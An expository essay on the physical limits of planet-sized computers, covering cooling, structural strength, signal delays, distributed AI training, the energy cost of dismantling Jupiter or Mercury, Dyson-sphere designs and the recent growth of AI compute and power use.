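Instead of waiting for heat to reach the surface by itself, a designer could pump coolant through the machine. But the pipes take up space. Every layer has to carry the heat from everything beneath it, so the outer layers need the most pipe. If V is the volume of computing material inside radius R, and X is the heat that a square metre of pipe opening can carry, Sandberg's blog post gives the growth of V as

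dV/dR = 4πR² − PV/X.

The first term is the area of a new layer, and the second is the part of that area that the pipes occupy. In a large sphere, the pipes fill nearly all the volume, leaving about 3X/(PR) of it for computing. Here too, then, the amount of computing machinery grows only as R².

Sandberg takes X to be about 100,000 watts. For quantum dots running at full speed in a sphere of one-kilometre radius, his formula leaves about 20 million cubic metres for computing, or 0.5 per cent of the volume. (The post gives 7.7 million, which appears to be an error.) At 3 per cent speed, the computer could fill 86 per cent of the same sphere. At that slower speed, the share falls to 0.5 per cent for a radius of 1,000 kilometres and 0.007 per cent for a sphere the size of Jupiter.

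The coolant must then release its heat. In a sphere this large, the pipes would deliver nearly 100,000 watts to each square metre of surface, but a surface at room temperature can radiate only about 460. The machine would therefore need radiators with roughly 200 times its own surface area. In a 1999 paper, Sandberg suggests a ring of large radiator sails in orbit, with pipes running down to the ground. Breaking the computer into a swarm of smaller ones would avoid much of this plumbing, but the parts would be farther apart.

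Sandberg concludes that a Jupiter-sized computer would be "tough" to build and an asteroid-sized one would be far easier. He expects that any planet-sized system would either compute reversibly or consist mostly of passive storage.

### Weight

A solid planet also has to support its own weight. The pressure at the centre of a sphere of radius R and uniform density ρ is 2πGρ²R²/3, where G is the gravitational constant. Sandberg estimates that diamond would give way when the work of pushing two neighbouring atoms together equals the energy of the bond between them, at about 1.6 × 10¹¹ pascals, or 1.6 million atmospheres. A diamond sphere would reach that pressure at its centre if its radius were 9,760 kilometres, about one and a half times Earth's radius and a seventh of Jupiter's.

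He calls this a rough estimate. Earth's inner core is solid at more than twice this pressure, but the estimate is relevant to fine machinery, which has to keep its shape.

According to Sandberg, halving the density would double the possible radius and quadruple the mass. By that rule, a machine with all of Jupiter's mass would need a radius of about 115,000 kilometres and a density less than a third of water's. The rule is optimistic because it assumes that lighter material can withstand the same pressure. A diamond foam would have less diamond in each cross-section to carry the load, so it would fail at a lower pressure.

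Sandberg also suggests ways to hold up a heavier structure. Streams of magnetic pellets could race around the equator in opposite directions, forming an arch that pushes outwards on whatever rests on it. Or the builder could give every component an electric charge, so that repulsion cancels gravity, though the structure would then attract opposite charges from the solar wind. He calls such schemes "Rube Goldberg solutions". They would need continuous power and produce more heat.

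### Zeus, a planet full of wires

Zeus, the cold diamond-like computer in Sandberg's 1999 paper, has a radius of 9,000 kilometres, just within his strength limit, but most of the machine does no computing.

The working parts are nodes 0.3 millimetres across, the distance light travels in a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), so each can act as a unit while switching once a picosecond. Each node has about 100 links, 99 per cent of them to neighbours. The other 1 per cent cross the planet, so a message can get between any two nodes in a few hops.

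Those few long links take up more than 99.9 per cent of Zeus. An average one is 12,000 kilometres long. Sandberg gives it a cross-section of 10⁻¹⁴ square metres, which makes it narrower than a wavelength of visible light, but it still takes up about 4,400 times as much space as a node. Two nodes share each link, so there is half a long link per node, and the wiring occupies about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. The nodes form a layer 1,350 metres thick on top of the wiring.

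On Sandberg's figures, the layer of nodes would be the same thickness on a larger planet. Doubling the radius doubles the length of the long links, so each node needs twice as much wiring, and the extra volume inside goes entirely to wire. The number of nodes therefore grows only with the surface area, as R². If each node needed more long links, the layer would be thinner.

This geometry also limits Zeus to about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes, a billionth of the number printed in the paper. Its outer layer has a volume of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres, and each node occupies 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres. Even if nodes filled the whole planet, with no wires, there would be only 10³² of them. Sandberg notes that each node would probably contain many small processors, which could raise the machine's total speed by up to 12 orders of magnitude, but only if their operations were almost perfectly reversible.

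Communication between the nodes is a harder problem. Sending a bit takes at least about kT of energy, roughly as much as erasing one. Zeus can radiate only 10¹⁰ watts at 4 K, so if all of that energy became heat, it could send at most 1.8 × 10³² bits a second. Each of its 2.5 × 10³⁰ links would then carry about 70 bits a second. Sandberg expects the machine to recover most of the energy, perhaps all but a thousandth. Even then, each link would carry only about 70,000 bits a second between nodes that perform a trillion operations a second.

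The low temperature is one reason Zeus can't erase or transmit more bits. At room temperature, it could radiate nearly 5 × 10¹⁷ watts, enough to erase or transmit about 600,000 times as many bits, but it would need 50 million times as much power.

### Waiting for light

No signal can travel faster than light, which takes about 0.04 seconds to cross an Earth-sized computer and 0.47 seconds to cross a Jupiter-sized one. Between two random points in the Jupiter-sized computer, light would take about 0.24 seconds on average, and a signal in glass fibre would take 50% longer.

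Whether this is slow depends on how much computing the parts do while a signal crosses the machine. A signal crosses a human brain in roughly the time a neuron needs before it can fire again, to within a factor of ten. In a microprocessor running at a billion cycles a second, a signal can cross the chip in about a third of a cycle. If the same processors filled Jupiter, each would go through almost half a billion cycles while a signal crossed the planet. To keep all its parts in step at a billion cycles a second, a computer would need a radius of less than 15 centimetres. A computer the size of Earth could keep its parts in step at about 25 cycles a second, and one the size of Jupiter at about two.

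Some critics conclude that physics gives small computers such an advantage that a planet-sized one would be pointless. The argument is strongest for fast minds. If a mind ran a million times faster than ours, Jupiter's half-second delay would feel to it like more than five days. Such a mind would be better off in a machine that fits on a table. Sandberg estimates that even a mind running at ordinary human speed could spread over only about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down, and Jupiter is almost five times as wide as that.

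Sandberg replies that a large system can work on several timescales at once. The parts within a small group stay synchronized, and the groups exchange results with each other less often. These groups form larger and slower ones, up to the whole planet. He points out that brains do something like this. Fast local circuits handle most perception and movement, slower systems step in when needed, and the person still feels like a single self acting in real time. A planet-wide mind could have many more levels, and its highest level might barely notice that it was slow.

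This is a good answer for work that divides into pieces. A company can run offices on several continents even when replies between them take hours, because most questions can be settled within one office. It doesn't help with a calculation in which every step needs results from the whole machine. In a computer as wide as Jupiter, such a calculation could run only about two steps a second, however many processors there were.

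Slower processors only partly solve the problem, because the machine in Sandberg's example does more computing as it grows but becomes less unified. Cutting the speed to 3 per cent lets each synchronized group be about 32 times as wide, but the whole machine grows a thousand times wider, so it contains about 32,000 times as many separate groups as before.

The parts of a large reversible computer are also hard to synchronize. The second part of *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) compares the problem to two wagons on crossing tracks. Each wagon controls a barrier that blocks the other, so neither can pass until both are at the crossing. In the computer, very little energy is available to push each part forward, so the parts wander back and forth with only a slight tendency, b, to go forward. A part that arrives early will almost certainly wander off again, because staying in place would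 erase the record of how long it had waited, which uses energy.

Parts working alone make progress at a rate proportional to b, but two parts that need to meet do so at a rate proportional to b², and three that must meet at once do so at a rate proportional to b³. If b is one in a thousand, meetings between two parts are a thousand times slower than separate work. As the machine grows, b shrinks as 1/√R, and the rate of communication between parts tends toward zero. The total rate across the machine, b² times the volume, is proportional to R², so a reversible computer that spends its time synchronizing pairs of parts scales no better than a conventional one.

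Earley suggests letting only a few parts communicate at a time and giving them a larger share of the energy. These parts could then work together about as fast as they work alone, but most of the planet would have to wait to communicate.

### Training one AI model on many chips

AI developers already face a smaller version of this problem. A language model is a stack of layers containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it processes text in short pieces called tokens. In each training step, the chips pass a batch of tokens through the layers in order, work back through the layers to find how each parameter should change, and then update all the parameters. Developers can divide a batch or a layer among thousands of chips, but each layer still needs the output of the one before, and each step needs the updated parameters from the previous step.

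Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the largest three-month training run these dependencies would allow. They assumed a model with 100 blocks of two layers each. One step requires 400 successive calculations, because the data must pass through every layer twice, forwards and back. Each calculation takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time to exchange data between chips, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

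About 2.2 billion such steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule of thumb is to use 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives a model with about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the largest possible run is around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, even with more chips.

A different bottleneck, the movement of data, appears earlier. As developers divide the work among more chips, each chip does less arithmetic for every byte it receives, until it spends much of its time waiting for data. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations of Nvidia's H100, this slowdown began at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 40 times the largest publicly estimated runs of 2025. Faster connections could raise this threshold. These theoretical estimates for 2024 hardware could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100, because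 they depend on the square of several uncertain numbers.

By the same method, the limit would fall to about 10²² FLOP if each of the 400 calculations had to wait for a signal to cross Jupiter. That is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A better design would keep each copy of the model within a small region, give each copy part of the batch, and combine only the updates. Sending the updates to Jupiter's centre and back takes 0.47 seconds. With one such exchange per step and the same batch size, the largest three-month run is about 10²⁷ FLOP. A Jupiter-sized computer running at 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s could do that much arithmetic in about two milliseconds, so it would be idle for almost all of the three months.

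One way to use more of the machine is to increase the batch. Each step estimates the best direction in which to change the parameters, and more data makes the estimate more precise. At some point, extra precision stops helping. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximate formula for the improvement from one step:

improvement = maximum ÷ (1 + b_noise/b).

Here b is the batch size and b_noise measures how much the gradient varies between individual examples. When b equals b_noise, the step achieves half the maximum improvement. A batch ten times larger achieves 91 per cent, so the last nine-tenths of the data adds less than the first tenth.

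Better models can be trained with larger batches, but nobody knows how quickly the useful batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main assumption is that a training run a million times larger could use batches ten times as large. Measurements published by the AI company DeepSeek suggest a factor of about a hundred. With DeepSeek's figure, a run could reach 3 × 10³³ FLOP before chips begin to sit idle, up from 2 × 10²⁸, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. To use all of the Jupiter computer in the example above, the batch would have to be roughly 70,000 times larger, at around 270 billion tokens.

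The other way is to combine updates less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each copy of the model trains separately for many steps before the copies average their changes. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), models trained this way with up to eight copies predicted text as well as models trained the standard way, and the method tolerated delays of several seconds at each exchange. Light could cross Jupiter several times in that interval. Researchers have done much less to check how well such models perform on practical tasks after further training.

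Later work reduces the communication further. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports up to 16 times less communication than DiLoCo and up to 3,000 times less than standard training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all copies agree after each exchange. The copies mix their parameters approximately, which keeps their disagreement small, and they continue to train during part of the mixing. A planet-wide system would probably need something similar, because some of its many parts would always be late or broken.

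These methods make distance much less of an obstacle, but results with eight copies don't show that a planet's worth of chips could train one model efficiently with billions. Adding copies also resembles enlarging the batch, and it should bring the same diminishing returns, because many copies that start from the same parameters will learn much the same things.

Running a trained model is far easier to spread out. Each copy can run in its own small region and answer questions without exchanging data with the rest of the planet. Even if each copy needed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a hundred times Hutter's upper estimate for a brain, Jupiter's 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s could run 800 billion copies at once.

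## Could Jupiter be taken apart and rebuilt as a computer?

Jupiter has no solid surface, and a rocket would have to reach about 60 kilometres a second to escape from its cloud tops. To turn the planet into a computer, builders would have to lift its material out of its gravity, separate the useful elements and make hardware from them.

### Lifting a planet out of its own gravity

Suppose that the builders strip a sphere of mass M and radius R layer by layer, and carry each layer so far away that it never falls back. The outermost layers cost the most per kilogram, because the whole planet still pulls on them. If the density is the same throughout, the total energy is

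U = 3GM²/5R.

If Jupiter had uniform density, pulling it apart against its own gravity would take about 2 × 10³⁶ joules, as much energy as the Sun radiates in 170 years. Humanity would take about 3 quadrillion years to use that much energy at its present rate. Jupiter is actually denser towards the centre, and a standard approximation to its interior raises the energy needed by about a quarter.

Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), gave a higher estimate of the energy needed to "disassemble and rearrange" a planet of Jupiter's size: about 10⁴⁴ ergs, which is 10³⁷ joules, or 800 years of the Sun's output. He didn't explain the figure. He wanted to spread the planet's matter around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance. Moving it there would change its orbital energy by only about an eighth of the energy needed to lift it out of the planet's gravity,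 so his estimate allows for much of the energy to be wasted. In a review of Dyson spheres, the astronomer Wright (2020) calculated that the Sun emits enough energy in under 1,000 years to unbind every atom of Jupiter and eject them all from the solar system.

Dyson thought taking Jupiter apart was "not absurd" because industry grows. At 1 per cent a year, he wrote, it would expand by a factor of 10¹² in about 3,000 years. Jupiter's mass would make a shell two or three metres thick, enough for a comfortable habitat and its machinery, though he counted all of that mass as building material.

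### Mostly fuel

Hydrogen makes up roughly 70 per cent of Jupiter's mass, and helium most of the rest. Scientists have to infer the amount of heavier elements from the planet's gravity, which NASA's Juno spacecraft has measured from orbit since 2016. Models fitted to those measurements contain very roughly 10 to 40 Earth masses of heavier elements, out of Jupiter's total of 318. The range is wide because physicists aren't sure how dense hydrogen becomes at millions of atmospheres of pressure. Many of the models also have a "dilute" core, in which rock and ice blend gradually into the hydrogen over a large part of the planet's radius, so the builders wouldn't find the heavy elements in a compact mass at the centre.

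If we leave out the hydrogen and helium, Dyson's shell shrinks from metres to a few centimetres.

Sandberg's diamond-like computer Zeus needs 1.8 Earth masses of carbon. In 1995 the Galileo probe found about four times as much carbon in Jupiter's atmosphere, relative to hydrogen, as there is in the Sun. That is about 1 per cent of the gas by mass. If the whole planet had this composition, it would contain a little over 3 Earth masses of carbon, enough for one Zeus and most of a second. If instead Jupiter's heavier elements occur in the same proportions as in the Sun, where carbon is about 18 per cent of them, the planet would hold between 1.8 and 7 Earth masses of carbon, enough for one to four machines. Both assumptions are uncertain because nobody has sampled the deep interior.

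Builders who only wanted the carbon could sort the gas on the spot and let the hydrogen fall back, though they would still have to sift at least half the planet. Lifting a kilogram from the cloud tops takes about 1.8 × 10⁹ joules, so lifting the carbon for one Zeus would take about 2 × 10³⁴ joules, or the Sun's total output for 19 months.

The hydrogen would be far more useful as fuel. Fusing it into helium would convert about 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy, releasing about 9 × 10⁴¹ joules, which could match the Sun's output for about 70 million years. A few millionths of that energy would be enough to dismantle the planet. But nobody knows how to build a reactor for ordinary hydrogen. The reaction is so slow that even the centre of the Sun produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre.

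Deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, fuses much more easily than ordinary hydrogen. About one hydrogen atom in 40,000 on Jupiter is deuterium. If reactors could extract and fuse all of it, they would release about 2 × 10³⁷ joules, which equals the Sun's output for some 2,000 years and is ten times the energy needed to take Jupiter apart. A computer limited to the 8 × 10¹⁷ watts that Jupiter now radiates could run on that energy for nearly a trillion years. Its owners wouldn't need sunlight, so they would have little reason to take the whole planet apart.

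### Starting with Mercury

The best-known plan for dismantling a planet starts with Mercury, which is small, rocky and close to the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, wanted to show that a civilization like ours could send probes to every galaxy within reach. By their estimate, the launches would take about six hours of the Sun's total output. To collect that much power, they proposed a swarm of solar collectors that Mercury would supply in a loop:

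1. Machines build one square kilometre of collectors on Mercury's surface.
2. The collectors power mining equipment and electromagnetic launchers, which throw rock off the planet.
3. Factories turn half of the rock into more collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun.
4. The new collectors send their power back to Mercury, where it pays for more mining.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power and that a tenth of this power goes into lifting rock. The rest is used to break up and process the material, or is lost. They allow five years between mining a batch of rock and having working collectors in orbit. Taking Mercury apart requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, about a millionth of the energy needed for Jupiter. On these assumptions, the work takes 31 years, and most of the mass leaves in the last four.

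The efficiencies have surprisingly little effect on how long the job takes. At Mercury's distance, a square metre of collector provides about 300 watts for lifting. It weighs 3.9 kilograms, and since half of the rock goes to other uses, builders have to lift 7.8 kilograms to make it. The collector supplies the energy for that lifting in less than two days, but the factories then add five years to each cycle. In a simple model with these numbers, the job takes 33 years, which is close to the published result. The model also lets us change one assumption at a time.

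| Assumption changed | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 33 years |
| Lifting takes ten times as much energy | 52 years |
| Building the collectors takes ten years | 58 years |
| Building the collectors takes six months | 5 years |

So the result depends mostly on how fast machines can turn rock into more machines without people slowing them down. Armstrong and Sandberg explicitly assume that humans will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including self-reproduction and intelligence, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. They expect such technology within the next few millennia. As evidence, they cite NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon and the acorn, which is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns.

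If those factories need AI that can do any engineering job, the intelligence explosion could well happen before the planet-sized computer is built, in which case the computer couldn't be its cause. But a factory might be able to reproduce without understanding anything, as an oak tree does through its acorns. Simple machines could then build enormous hardware before anyone knew how to build a superintelligence. However, an acorn grows in soil and air that suit it, using a design that evolution tested over millions of years. A mining system on Mercury would probably need a good deal of intelligence to cope with breakdowns, changing ores and its own growth, though nobody has shown how much.

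The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* raises a more immediate objection, which is heat. Near the end of the 33 years in our model, the swarm would be sending about 6 × 10²³ watts to Mercury. If nine-tenths of that turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach nearly 19,000 K to radiate it away. The best heat-resistant materials melt at around 4,000 K, and much of the ground would melt at 2,000 K.

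The blog post makes the more favourable assumption that lifting produces only as much heat as useful work. On that assumption, the builders could finish in about 170 years with the surface at 3,000 K, or about 14,000 years at 1,000 K. They could finish sooner by moving the factories into orbit, making lighter collectors and leaving most of Mercury alone. Removing only the outer 1 per cent of the planet's mass would take less than 2 per cent of the energy needed to dismantle all of it.

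The same reasoning gives a much longer time for Jupiter. If its surface stayed at 1,000 K and, as before, lifting material produced equal amounts of heat and useful work, the planet would take about 20 million years to dismantle. Even with launchers that wasted only 1 per cent of their energy, it would take around 200,000 years. The figure of 170 years of sunlight measures the energy needed and is a poor guide to how long the work would take.

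Solar collectors built from the planet's own material could power the disassembly of Mercury, but not of Jupiter. Sunlight is about 180 times weaker at Jupiter than at Mercury, and each kilogram takes about 200 times as much energy to lift. Most of the lifted material is hydrogen and helium. At the same efficiencies, a collector orbiting at Jupiter's distance would need between 600 and 2,600 years to collect the energy used to lift its own material, compared with two days at Mercury. Builders would have to bring power from closer to the Sun or use fusion.

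### A ball or a swarm

Even if the builders had the material, a ball would be a poor use of it, because a ball has little surface for losing heat relative to its volume.

Sandberg's second design, Uranos, is a swarm of independent machines orbiting the Sun at the Earth's distance. They range from solar collectors hundreds of kilometres wide to microscopic devices that travel between the others and repair them. At that distance an unshielded object settles at about 395 K. Sandberg gives Uranos 3 × 10²⁵ watts of usable power, enough to erase 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ bits a second. (He describes this as 30 per cent of the Sun's output, but it is about 8 per cent. The full 30 per cent would allow nearly four times as many erasures.)

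That is about 10 million times as many erasures as Jupiter could make at its current heat output, and 30 trillion times as many as Zeus could make. With chips like today's, which do about 10¹² FLOP per joule, Uranos would run at 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP/s.

The swarm would also need reversible computing much less than Zeus would. Sandberg estimates that the solar system outside the Sun holds 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms of matter other than hydrogen and helium. At the density of diamond, this would make about 2 × 10³³ processing nodes of the size he uses for Zeus. (He gives 10³⁹, which doesn't match his own dimensions.) If each node performed one operation every picosecond, the swarm would perform 2 × 10⁴⁵ operations a second. Uranos could erase several bits for each operation, while Zeus could erase only one bit for every 200 million.

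But the parts of the swarm are farther apart, so a signal between two distant nodes takes 660 seconds on average, compared with about a quarter of a second inside a ball the size of Jupiter. Sandberg suggests combining the designs, with the swarm doing the processing and cold bodies like Zeus orbiting outside it as archives.

A single rigid shell around the Sun would have no such advantage over a swarm, and it would be unstable. The Sun's gravity pulls on every part of a uniform hollow sphere, but these pulls cancel exactly wherever the Sun is inside it, so nothing would keep the shell centred. Wright explains that after any small push, the shell would drift until it hit the Sun unless engines held it in place.

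### Nested shells

In Bradbury's Matrioshka brain, each layer of machines can run on the waste heat of the layer inside it because the outer layers are larger and therefore cooler. If a layer at a distance R from the centre of the Sun absorbs everything and radiates it outwards, its temperature is

T = T* √(R*/R),

where T* is the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K, and R* is the Sun's radius. A layer at 1,000 K would orbit at about a sixth of the Earth's distance. One at 100 K would have to be fifteen times as far out as the Earth.

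The design looks thrifty, since it uses the same energy several times. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, showed that for an ideal computer it gains nothing. Erasing a bit produces a fixed amount of entropy, k ln 2, so the number of erasures depends on how much entropy the machine can add to the sunlight before the energy leaves. For a layer that receives radiation at temperature T₁ and emits it at a lower temperature T₂, the maximum number of erasures a second is

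C × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁), with C = 4L/(3k ln 2).

L is the Sun's power output. The factor of 4/3 appears because radiation carries a third more entropy than the same energy flowing as ordinary heat.

Now put one layer at T₁ and another outside it at T₂. Together they can erase

C × (1/T₁ − 1/T*) + C × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = C × (1/T₂ − 1/T*)

bits a second. T₁ has cancelled, so the outer layer alone could have done all the work. The inner layer only changes where some of the computing happens, and somebody has to build and steer it. If the equipment that converts radiation into power is imperfect in the way that real heat engines are, adding inner layers makes the total worse.

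The result holds only for computers close to the Landauer limit. Today's chips use hundreds of thousands of times more energy than that, and their energy per operation doesn't fall in proportion to temperature. For such machines, each layer that reuses the same energy adds computing power. In Wright's example, five layers at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K extract about 3.6 times the Sun's output in useful work, while a single layer can never extract more than that output. So Bradbury's design would suit computers far from the Landauer limit and would become pointless as they approached it. Even for inefficient computers the gain is modest, because the layer at 10 K would have to be more than 1,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

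Wright also asked how far from the Sun a limited amount of material should go. Moving it outwards makes it cooler, which reduces the energy needed for each erasure, but it also catches less light. For a small amount of material, the loss of light matters more. The ideal distance for most kinds of work is only about 1.6 solar radii from the Sun's centre, where the temperature would be about 4,600 K, so in practice the material should be as close as the parts can withstand. Once the builders have enough material to block most of the Sun, they can use the rest to make the sphere larger and colder, but the computing rate then grows only as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass adds about 20 per cent.

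Wright's 2020 review was more favourable to large, cold spheres. It used the same fourth-root rule, under which doubling the computing takes 16 times as much material, but it compared each sphere with the best that physics allows, a vast one at about 4 K. A sphere at the Earth's distance reaches only about 1 per cent of that maximum, which made further expansion seem well worthwhile. In the later paper, Wright restored a missing factor of 4/3, which hardly affects the choice of size, and took into account that mass takes effort to acquire. Small, hot spheres do better when judged by the computing gained from each extra kilogram.

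Jupiter's material would therefore add much less computing power than its mass suggests. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, half of Mercury is enough to surround the Sun and catch all its light. Jupiter's heavier elements weigh roughly 400 to 1,400 times as much as that. If the builders added them at the same thickness, the sphere would grow from Mercury's orbit to 7 to 15 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and cool from about 630 K to between 100 and 150 K. By the fourth-root rule, it could then erase only four to six times as many bits a second as the smaller sphere.

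Jupiter's extra matter would be more useful for memory, since storage grows in direct proportion to mass. It would also be more useful to builders who had mastered reversible computing and were no longer limited by erasures. Other builders could get between a sixth and a quarter of a Jupiter computer's processing power from Mercury alone, using about a millionth of the energy needed to dismantle Jupiter.

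## How fast can computing power grow from here, and what would stop it first?

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts (a gigawatt, or GW, is a billion watts). Jupiter radiates 8 × 10¹⁷ watts of heat, about 15 million times as much. Growing from the first figure to the second would take only 24 doublings, and the power used by AI has recently doubled about once a year.

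### Computing power today

People who count AI chips usually convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would do the same work. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 15 million would provide 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives a higher count of 21.3 million by the end of 2025, up from 2.5 million in early 2024.

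Estimates of AI's power use vary more. A week after the January count, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared AI's power capacity with New York State's peak demand, around 30 GW. The AI figure probably includes cooling and other equipment as well as the chips.

In January, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. In October, it reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. The January figure covers all existing chips, while the October figure covers only new sales, but if sales keep growing steadily, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Some of the growth comes from better chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI processors, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined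 computing power of those shipments doubled.

The largest single data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by the rocket company SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 stock-market listing, gives a combined figure of about 1 GW for its two Colossus complexes. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

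OpenAI's figures show how much of the growth comes from efficiency. The company had about 0.2 GW of electrical capacity for computing at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that its computing power rose from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over those two years. Electrical capacity therefore grew between nine and ten times and computing power about sixteen times, so each watt did roughly a third more computing every year. At that rate, chips would take nearly half a century to reach the Landauer limit.

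### Counting the doublings

If total computing power multiplies by 2.5 each year and each watt delivers a third more computing each year, the electricity supply has to multiply by about 1.9 each year. The table rounds this to one doubling a year and starts from the 55 GW that all data centres used in 2025. The figure for world electricity use comes from The Next Web.

| Power level | Watts | Doublings from 55 GW | Year, at one doubling a year |
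|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity use today | 4 × 10¹² | 6 | 2031 |
| All human energy use today | 2 × 10¹³ | 8.5 | 2034 |
| 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 14 | 2039 |
| Jupiter's radiated heat | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 24 | 2049 |
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 53 | 2078 |

It would be a mistake to treat these years as forecasts, because the last doubling before the Jupiter figure would add 4 × 10¹⁷ watts in a single year, or 100,000 times the electricity the world uses now.

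The dates also depend heavily on which trend we extrapolate. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses a growth rate of 15 per cent a year, based on data centres over the last five years. At that rate a doubling takes nearly five years, and the Jupiter date moves from 2049 to about 2140.

AI's faster growth has come partly from taking a larger share of existing resources, and a share can't pass 100 per cent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* describes this happening among companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world's total has grown, which was possible because other firms held much of the supply. Once the two labs have most of it, they can grow only as fast as factories produce chips. AI as a whole faces a similar limit, because it has been drawing electricity, factory space and capital from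 the rest of the economy.

### Power, chips and money

Electricity is probably the tightest of these constraints in the United States. According to SpaceX, US generation grew by 0.1 per cent a year from 2008 to 2023 and by less than 3 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, when China's grew about twice as fast. Getting a grid connection for a large new data centre in the US or Europe takes five to eight years, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*.

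World electricity use grows by nearly 3 per cent a year, or about 100 GW. Suppose AI uses 10 GW now and doubles its use every year. The first five doublings would add 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 GW, so the fifth would take more than the world's yearly increase, leaving nothing for electric cars, heating or other industry.

Developers have found ways around the queue. xAI opened its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, in an existing factory building powered partly by the company's own gas turbines. A new 100-megawatt site normally takes about two years. In April 2026 Philip Johnston, who runs the space start-up Starcloud, predicted to WYSU (2026) that within six months companies would be leaving chips in warehouses for lack of power. Chip sales were still rising steeply six months later, so buyers at least expected to have power for them.

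In China, chips are scarcer than power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own processors, has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. AI processors also need stacks of very fast memory beside them, and three companies make nearly all of it. A new factory for processors or memory costs many billions of dollars and takes years to build.

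SpaceX, Tesla and Intel hope to get past this with Terafab, a project that aims eventually to make a terawatt (1,000 GW) of computing hardware every year. That is about eighteen times the average power used by all data centres combined in 2025. When SpaceX filed its prospectus, it had agreed only a general framework with Tesla, with no timetable, milestones or budget.

There is enough money for a few more doublings of computing power. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI concludes that building much faster would require "dramatic economic changes". At a constant price for computing, seven doublings would push annual spending above world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. Falling prices would allow more growth, but a thousandfold improvement in computing per dollar would add only ten doublings.

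Spending on AI also far exceeds the income from it. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $818 million and capital spending of $7.7 billion. Investors will fund that only while they expect much larger revenue later. Once AI takes up a large part of the economy, it can grow only as fast as the economy does, unless AI becomes able to build chips and factories much faster than people can. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles every 23 years.

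### How much heat can the Earth take?

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that this heat, rather than data or capital, will be the main bottleneck on AI in the coming decades. But all human energy use now releases about 2 × 10¹³ watts, only about 0.017 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Zhu and Zhu include an absolute limit on heat in their equations but do not estimate its value.

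Nachtrieb and Smith do estimate one. The Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, P, which is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. To stay at a steady temperature it must radiate the same amount back into space. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so if people add D watts of heat from fuel, the temperature rises from T₀ to T, where

D = P × [(T/T₀)⁴ − 1].

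If the temperature T is set at 373 K, the boiling point of water, the power D is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ watts, or nearly 22,000 times present human energy use. Energy use growing at an annual rate r would reach D in ln(22,000)/r years, or about 10/r. That is 1,000 years at 1 per cent growth and 67 years at 15 per cent.

The calculation has a small error. It concerns heating the ground to the boiling point of water, but it sets T₀ to 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates into space. The ground is warmer, averaging 288 K, because greenhouse gases hold heat in. Comparing the boiling point with the ground's current temperature shortens the estimate from 67 years to 62.

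The growth rate matters more. This example applies the 15 per cent growth of data centres to all human energy use, although data centres account for less than 0.3 per cent of it. If only the data centres' 55 GW grows at 15 per cent, it takes about 106 years to reach the boiling level. In a separate simulation, AI's demand grows at 15 per cent and everything else at 2 per cent.

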